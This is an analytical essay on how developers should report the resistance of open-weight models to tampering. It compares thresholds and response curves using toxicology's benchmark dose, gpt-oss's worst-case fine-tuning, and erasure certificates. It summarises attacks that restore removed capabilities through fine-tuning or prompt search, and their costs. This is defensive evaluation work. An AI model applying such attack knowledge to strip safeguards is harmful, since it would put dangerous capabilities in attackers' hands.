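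Attackers may not need fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked TAR and a second defence without fine-tuning, and raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. These attacks count as zero effort if effort is measured in fine-tuning steps.

A curve fitted to the original TAR results would have been almost flat, probably with a narrow confidence interval, and accurate for most of those attacks. Developers of closed models can allow for unknown attacks by testing with more access than users have, as Che and colleagues did when they used fine-tuning to estimate what new prompts might extract. Developers of open-weight models can't do this, because attackers already have full access.

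### A certificate for erased concepts

The success of prompt searches against image models with an erased concept kept rising with the query budget, so Mansi and colleagues propose a certificate that doesn't depend on how long the search runs. It is an upper bound, with 99% confidence, on the probability that the model will generate the erased concept.

They take 600 prompts about the concept, as encoded by the text encoder, and move each one by many random distances along a direction associated with the concept. This gives about 138,000 altered prompts, and the erased model makes pictures from about 12,000 of them. One classifier checks whether an altered prompt still expresses the concept, and another checks whether the picture shows it.

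The bound is the sum of four parts:

- the share of altered prompts that no longer express the concept, which the researchers cautiously count as failures
- the share of pictures that show the concept
- the error rates of the two classifiers, measured on labelled examples
- margins for sampling error

The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the sampling error below ε with a failure probability of δ, an evaluator needs n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) samples. For a margin of 1.5 percentage points and a δ of 0.4%, n is about 12,270 pictures.

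For violent content in SDXL-Turbo, an image model with nothing erased, the parts of the bound add up to 26.8 + 15.8 + 27.1 + 4.0 = 73.7%. Only 15.8 points come from pictures in which the classifier detected violence. Most of the bound is an allowance for failed alterations and classifier errors.

Mansi and colleagues applied the certificate to six erasure methods on two image models. On average, the bounds exceeded attack success rates by 16.2 percentage points, which they interpret as risk that the attacks missed. Some of the gap may be missed risk, but the bounds also include allowances for error that the success rates leave out. The average also includes weak attacks, and counting only the strongest attack in each of the 36 combinations of model, method and type of concept reduces the average gap in their results to about 11 points.

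In four of the 36 cases, an attack's success rate exceeded the bound. For artistic styles erased with MACE, for instance, the bound was 42.7%, but one search succeeded 50.2% of the time. Mansi and colleagues call this a minor limitation because the successful prompts were mostly meaningless strings of words, but an attacker has no reason to care whether a prompt makes sense.

These cases don't contradict the mathematics, because the bound applies to an average over the altered prompts, and the searches covered other inputs. Some of the lowest bounds are harder to explain. On the smaller model, SD-Turbo, the two classifiers were 94.2% and 93.1% accurate, so their errors and the sampling margins should add about 17 percentage points to every bound. Yet the average bound for artistic styles erased with UCE was only 5.1%, which would require the classifiers to be far more accurate for those styles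 than they were overall.

Even a correct bound covers only a single picture, so someone who makes many has a better chance of getting the concept at least once. The bound also applies only to the neighbourhoods of the 600 original prompts. For new prompts about the same concept, 600 independent samples would justify a margin of about 7 points instead of 1.5. Finally, the bound holds only if the weights are unchanged, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning.

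### The range, the methods and the date

A claim about effort should state the largest budget tested and the attacks used. "The score stayed below 30% for 10,000 steps in five runs of each of four fine-tuning attacks" is more useful than "the model resists fine-tuning". If the developer also forecasts results for larger budgets, it should label the forecast as an extrapolation and show how the forecast changes with the assumed ceiling.

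*TamperBench* is a good example of how to describe attack methods. Hossain and colleagues list each attack by type and report both the highest harmfulness score and the average over the malicious attacks. The average gives some idea of how much an attacker would have to search to find a method that works. Such reporting is rare. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

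The claim should also have a date for re-testing, which the developer can base partly on falling prices. Suppose the claim concerns attackers who can spend $250 on computing, and the tests covered attacks costing up to $1,000. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Ord assumed, then after one year $250 will pay for the largest attack tested. After that, the same attackers could afford larger attacks than the tests covered.

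A new kind of attack should prompt a re-test sooner. If an open-weight model then fails, its developer can't recall it but can avoid relying on the same safeguard in the next release.

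## Should a safety claim report a threshold, a curve or both?

Toxicologists have faced the same choice. They measure how animals respond to several doses of a chemical, but a regulator needs a single limit on how much people may eat or breathe. Toxicologists used to report a threshold. Since the 1980s, many have instead fitted a curve to the responses and taken one number from it.

### No-effect levels and benchmark doses

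Toxicologists traditionally report the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which the experimenters detected no harm. Regulators divide it by uncertainty factors to allow for differences between animals and people and for gaps in the data, then treat the result as a safe exposure.

A dose at the NOAEL can still have effects, because a small study can miss a large effect. If none of 10 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 31%, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012). If none of 50 falls ill, the upper limit is 7%. (Both figures come from two-sided intervals, so they are slightly higher than the earlier formula for failed attacks would give.) In simulations and reanalyses of animal studies, doses at the NOAEL raised the rate of harm by about 5% to 20% on average.

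The NOAEL also has to be one of the doses the experimenters happened to choose. An evaluator who reported the longest attack with no detectable recovery would have both problems. Suppose an invented model, Model G, has an expected score of 26.5% after 10 steps of fine-tuning, 29.4% after 50, 31.7% after 100 and 34.8% after 200. The table uses the critical limits for tests of 100 and 1,273 four-option questions.

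| Checkpoints scored (steps) | Questions | Score needed to report recovery | Longest attack without detectable recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 100 and 1,000 | 100 | 33% | 100 steps |
| 50, 200 and 1,000 | 100 | 33% | 50 steps |
| 10, 100 and 1,000 | 1,273 | 27.1% | 10 steps |

The model is the same in every row, and the most sensitive test gives the least reassuring figure. Toxicologists know this problem. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), that studies with less statistical power tend to produce higher no-observed-adverse-effect levels (NOAELs). A company that tests fewer animals may therefore get a more lenient limit.

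In 1984 Crump proposed an alternative, the benchmark dose. It takes three steps:

1. The analyst chooses a small but meaningful effect, such as a 10% extra risk of harm.
2. The analyst fits a curve to the results at all doses and finds the dose that produces this effect, which is the benchmark dose.
3. The analyst calculates a lower confidence limit for that dose, and the regulator uses the limit in place of the NOAEL.

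"Extra risk" is the share of animals harmed among those that would otherwise have stayed healthy. On a four-option test, a 10% extra risk corresponds to a score of 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 32.5%, the expected score of a model that knows a tenth of the answers and guesses the rest. Model G reaches this score after about 123 steps. The lower limit on that number might be 90 steps if the evaluator used many questions and several training runs, and 20 steps if it used few. With this limit, poor data make the model look less safe, so the developer has a reason to test it well.

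In its current guidance, EFSA prefers the benchmark dose to the NOAEL. It recommends averaging over a standard set of curves, so that the result doesn't depend on one formula, and using the ratio of the upper to the lower limit as a measure of uncertainty. EPA asks analysts to always report the dose for a 10% extra risk, even if they base the regulatory limit on another level, because this makes chemicals easier to compare. *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*, by the British toxicity advisory committee COT, notes that the benchmark dose, like the NOAEL, isn't a dose without effects. With the benchmark dose, however, the analyst fixes the size of the effect in advance.

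European pesticide law still requires the NOAEL, according to *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process*, and assessors fall back on it when they can't fit a curve. This can happen when every exposed group shows the maximum response, or when only the highest dose has a significant effect, as in *Update of the safety assessment of N,N‐bis(2‐hydroxyethyl)alkyl(C8‐C18)amines (FCM No 19)*, an assessment of chemicals used in plastics.

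In Che and colleagues' tests, a single training step undid much of the unlearning. With Yin and colleagues' strengthened RMU, recovery jumped only at 100 examples. Until someone tests more example counts around that jump, "recovery begins between 50 and 100 examples" describes it better than a fitted curve.

### Two models that pass the same test

Two invented models, G and S, both have a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 65%. Model G recovers gradually, with a half-recovery effort of 1,000 steps and a slope h of 0.7. Model S recovers suddenly, with a half-recovery effort of 400 steps and a slope of 4.

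| Fine-tuning steps | Model G | Model S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 25.2% |
| 200 | 34.8% | 27.4% |
| 330 | 37.6% | 37.7% |
| 400 | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 64.0% |
| 10,000 | 58.3% | 65.0% |

Suppose a rule requires a model to score below 35% after 100 steps of fine-tuning. Both models pass, and Model S looks much safer because its score has hardly moved. But the curves cross near 330 steps, and by 1,000 steps Model S has recovered nearly all of the capability, while Model G has recovered half.

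A regulator relying on a benchmark dose would have missed the danger. Model S needs about 277 steps to reach a 10% extra risk and Model G only 123, so Model S still looks safer. Toxicologists have good reason to concentrate on the low end of the curve, because a regulator can keep the amount of a pesticide in food low. The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit the dose that attackers choose. A safety claim about a model therefore needs the upper part of the curve as well.

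Underestimating the attacker's effort would also matter more for Model S than for Model G. If the evaluator expects the attacker to run 200 steps and the attacker runs 400, Model G's score rises by only 4 points, while Model S's rises by nearly 18. A limit just before a steep rise leaves little margin for error, and a reader who sees only "27% after 200 steps" can't tell that the rise is there.

### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

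OpenAI faced a decision of this kind with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Before publishing the weights, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has machine learning expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

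$1 million buys 250,000 processor-hours at the $4 per hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. That is about 12% of the 2.1 million hours that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives for training the model. The $1 million is also thousands of times the computing cost of the attacks on filtered models.

The researchers trained one version of the model to stop refusing. They trained others to do well in biology using a web browser, or in hacking contests. They then judged the results against the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

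No test score directly measures whether a model has reached OpenAI's High capability threshold, so Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about equal on average. In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High.

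Wallace and colleagues also asked how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well. They hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so gpt-oss probably added less than the comparison suggests. But they warn that each release in a series could look harmless beside the last while together they add up to a serious risk. Comparisons with existing models therefore also need an absolute limit.

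The study includes parts of several response curves. During the biology training, the score on long-form questions about biological threats rose from almost zero, when the model mostly refused to answer, to above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Putting several answers to a vote didn't improve the score on another biology test. For professional-level hacking challenges, the researchers fitted a curve to the success rate over repeated attempts and estimated that 75% success would take 367 attempts. They note that this many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an intruder who must stay unnoticed on a live system.

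The decision rested on the comparison with o3 at one very large budget, not on any of these curves. A very large budget is a sensible place to put a threshold, because a low score there means low scores at smaller budgets too.

The comparison also had weaknesses, because o3, its stand-in for the limit, was already close to that limit. METR (2025), which reviewed the methods before the release, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether the model can find errors in laboratory procedures, so much of the comparison depended on that one test. A curve of ProtocolQA scores against training effort would have shown whether the fine-tuned model was levelling off below the experts or still catching up.

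Outsiders also can't check how far the model was from the High threshold. METR asked for clear criteria for that level. OpenAI replied that it sets internal thresholds for biology before testing, but did not share them. METR also asked for plots of score against run-time compute in both biology and hacking. OpenAI provided them for only one evaluation, but METR counted the request as met. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review.

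The tested attack may not have been the best one available. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the filtered documents might have added more capability.

### The case for thresholds, and the replies

A yes-or-no release decision requires a threshold, but the threshold can be set on a curve, as it is with a benchmark dose. Release decisions can also have more than two outcomes. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer choosing among such options needs to know which attackers each one would keep out, and a single score can't show that.

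Rules need a fixed test that two laboratories would run the same way. Fitting a curve gives the analyst more choices, including the formula, the assumed ceiling and the range of budgets, and a developer could pick the most flattering combination. Toxicologists dealt with this by standardising the choices, as in EFSA's set of curves. Elicitation researchers have no agreed standard yet. That is a fair reason to keep the rule simple and require raw scores at several fixed budgets rather than a fitted curve.

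Developers can also build a safeguard to pass a fixed test. If they know that the attack stops at 100 steps, they can do well with a defence that lasts for 150. Model S shows what such a defence might look like. Scores at 300 and 1,000 steps would reveal that it fails under longer attacks.

Measuring a curve adds less expense than it seems, because evaluators can score saved checkpoints from one long training run, and most of the extra expense is in running the test again. In animal toxicity studies, where each dose needs its own subjects, EPA (2015) advises that more dose groups are generally better for estimating a benchmark dose, even when the total number of animals stays the same. An evaluator could similarly spread a fixed number of test runs over more elicitation budgets. The added expense is a bigger concern when each budget needs its own training run, or when each test takes an AI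 agent hours to complete.

The last objection is that attackers can learn from a published curve how much an attack costs. Wallace and colleagues faced a similar problem. They described their training only in general terms and kept the modified weights private, and judged that openness about the process was worth the remaining risk. A developer can likewise publish a curve's scores and budgets but give the recipes only to independent evaluators. Attackers can also learn about costs from a threshold, since "resists attacks costing up to $1,000" gives them a rough starting budget. Once the weights are public, anyone can measure the cost. If the curve shows that $50 restores a dangerous skill, the developer's main problem is the planned release, which hiding the curve would not make safer.

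Reporting only a curve also has a serious weakness. If nobody has set a limit in advance, the developer can look at the results and then argue that the reassuring part of the curve is the part that matters. METR suggests that developers should ideally publish defined thresholds and not update them for each new model. Much of a threshold's value comes from this commitment, which a developer can make while still reporting the curve.

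### What frameworks and model reports ask for

Current practice mostly combines detailed testing with a threshold defined in words. OpenAI describes its decisions about the High level as holistic, based on test results, threat models and available safeguards. It sometimes applies the level without proof that a model has reached it. When it released GPT-5, it said it had no definitive evidence that the reasoning version could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. This resembles the toxicologists' use of a lower confidence limit, except that outsiders cannot see how large the margin was.

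The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. It sorts models into three zones according to whether the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, tolerable with restrictions or unacceptable. It also asks developers to report the risk in a way that reflects uncertainty about safeguards, which a pass or fail alone can't do.

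The same framework describes four kinds of attacker:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can run low-rank fine-tuning on a single machine
- professional teams, who can carry out full fine-tuning and build agents
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to a developer's

An evaluator could mark a budget for each group on the effort axis. But the framework also points out that a professional team or a well-resourced actor can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. For open weights, the evaluator should therefore use the budget of the richest group likely to share its work, even if the developer is mainly worried about novices.

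Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model's maximum capability is getting harder to determine because better tools and more run-time computing keep raising it. They observe that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. The answer for one actor is a point on a response curve, and answers for several actors give part of the curve. AISI's researchers go further and recommend reporting the curve itself for run-time computing.

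### Squeezing the curve into one number

A single number is easier to rank and remember than a curve, but the ranking depends on which number is reported, as the two invented models show.

| Summary | Model G | Model S | Looks safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score after 100 steps | 31.7% | 25.2% | S |
| Score after 1,000 steps | 45.0% | 64.0% | G |
| Steps to reach 35% | 208 | 304 | S |
| Steps to reach 50% | 2,075 | 454 | G |
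| Highest score approached | 65% | 65% | neither |
| Average score over the first 1,000 steps | 39.0% | 47.6% | G |
| The same average on a logarithmic axis, from step 1 | 30.7% | 30.3% | S, barely |

If every curve has levelled off by a given level of elicitation effort, the score at that level gives readers most of what they need. If scores are still climbing, the reported score depends on where the evaluator stopped. Some evaluators try to avoid this by reporting the score at the plateau, but not every curve reaches one within the effort available, and two models with the same plateau can need very different amounts of effort to reach it.

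The expenditure needed to reach a fixed score is closer to what a safety claim is about, because it is what an attacker would have to spend. It has no finite value if the model never reaches that score. Comparing two models' expenditures at one score describes the whole difference between them only if their relative potency is the same at every score. Of Models G and S, the one that needs less expenditure to reach 35% needs more to reach 50%.

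An evaluator can also compare the attack with the attacker's best alternative, such as hiring an expert or attacking a model that is already public, and report the largest budget at which the new model still gives at least as good a result. If Model S were already public and a developer wanted to release Model G, this budget would be about 330 steps. The release would help attackers with smaller budgets, while those with larger budgets would do better with Model S. This number is directly relevant to the release decision, but it is unstable when the two curves are almost parallel, because a small error in either can greatly change where they cross. It doesn't exist if the new model is better at every budget.

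An average over the whole curve uses all the data, but the result depends on the scale of the axis. On a linear axis up to 1,000 steps, steps 500 to 1,000 get half the weight, which makes Model G look much safer. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 1 to 10 steps gets as much weight as the range from 100 to 1,000, and the difference between the models almost disappears.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose an average that also takes general ability into account. They fine-tune a model on biology texts for 500 steps, test it every 100 steps, and calculate

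TRI = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

Here safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. TRI stands for "tamper resistance integral", but the published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are in effect averages over the attack. Because safety is multiplied by capability, a model that is safe but useless can't earn a high score. Dahlgren and Muhamed also have good reason to test during the attack, because a model that holds out for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state.

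They tested eleven models. Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft with no added defence against tampering, came first with 0.358. A version of Llama 3 8B with the TAR defence came last with 0.145. (The text of the paper gives 0.161.)

The formula makes such a ranking possible because it measures the level of safety and capability, not how much of a removed skill comes back. Suppose an ordinary model gets 50% of the hazardous questions right and 72% of the general ones, and fine-tuning changes neither figure. Its TRI is (1 − 0.50) × 0.72 = 0.36. A second model has lost almost all of its hazardous knowledge and stays at 28% on the hazardous questions throughout the attack, but scores only 45% on the general ones. Its TRI is (1 − 0.28) × 0.45, or about 0.32. The ordinary model ranks higher even though nobody has removed any knowledge from it. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini's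 result may come from its carefully selected synthetic training data. They could be right, but the integral can't distinguish a model that never learned the hazardous material from a capable model that still knows a fair amount of it.

The safety term is also higher when a model's answers are broken. Pure guessing would give a safety of 0.75, but the TAR model averaged 0.917, so it got only about 8% right. The cause is probably unusable answers, since its average capability was 0.144, also well below what guessing would give on most such tests.

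Small differences in score are weak evidence that one model should rank above another. The version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, a gap of 0.005. But changing the number of examples per step from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. Each test also used only 100 questions, and the defended and undefended models came from different versions of Llama.

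The spacing of the tests also matters. If the evaluator joins the six measurements with straight lines, the score before the attack carries a 10% weight in the average, even if the safeguard fails at the first step. Many unlearning methods fail that early, and a test at step 100 can't show whether a collapse took one step or 90. The measurements behind the TRI are more informative than the TRI itself, and Dahlgren and Muhamed publish them as separate curves of safety and capability.

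### A report that combines both

A useful report would start with a limit that the developer sets before testing and ties to a named attacker. It would then give the curve on both sides of that attacker's budget. In the example below, a developer has tried to remove biological knowledge from a hypothetical open-weight model.

| Part of the report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Named attacker | A professional team with public documents and $500 for computing |
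| Limit, set before testing | The upper 95% limit of the score must stay below 35% at $500 |
| Methods | Three kinds of fine-tuning and one prompt search, with five runs of each at the chosen settings |
| What the budget includes | Failed runs and the search for settings, but not wages or data |
| Largest budget tested | $2,000 |
| Reference model | The same design, trained without the biology texts |
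| Date and prices | December 2026, at $4 per processor-hour |

The results would follow, with the best score found at each budget.

| Computing budget | Treated model (95% interval) | Reference model | Treated model's general ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 26% (24–28%) | 26% | 61% |
| $5 | 27% (24–30%) | 26% | 61% |
| $50 | 29% (26–32%) | 27% | 60% |
| $500 | 33% (30–36%) | 29% | 60% |
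| $2,000 | 41% (37–45%) | 33% | 58% |

The model fails because the interval around its estimated score of 33% at $500 reaches 36%, which is above the 35% limit. The evaluator can also express this result as a benchmark cost. If the points are joined by straight lines on a logarithmic axis, the estimate reaches 35% at about $710, but the upper end of the interval reaches it at about $280, which the attacker can afford.

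The developer could respond by running more tests. Four times as many independent runs would roughly halve the interval, and if the estimate stayed at 33%, the model would then pass. The NOAEL lacks this incentive to test more. Even if the model passed, the curve would give a reason for caution, because the score rises by 8 points between $500 and $2,000. A decision-maker might accept the model if its score leveled off at 33%, but hesitate if it passed narrowly just before a steep rise.

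In the other columns, the reference model scores 4 points lower at $500, which suggests that some of the biology knowledge is still in the weights, so the developer shouldn't say it is gone. The reference curve would need its own interval to settle this. General ability barely changes, so the low scores at small budgets aren't caused by general damage to the model.

A reader concerned about a different attacker can use the same table. The model is clearly over the limit for a group with $2,000. It is clearly under the limit for a person with $5, unless a richer group has already published a modified copy. A report that gave only the result "failed at $500" would have left readers guessing about both cases.

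The developer could add an uncertainty factor, as toxicologists do, by requiring the model to stay under the limit at several times the named budget. The EPA describes a factor of up to 10 for studies in which even the lowest dose caused harm. A factor of 10 would raise the test budget here from $500 to $5,000. There is little evidence for any particular factor for AI models. TAR's claimed resistance fell about tenfold when other researchers attacked it, so a factor of 10 would have been barely enough in that case, and one case is weak evidence about the next attack.
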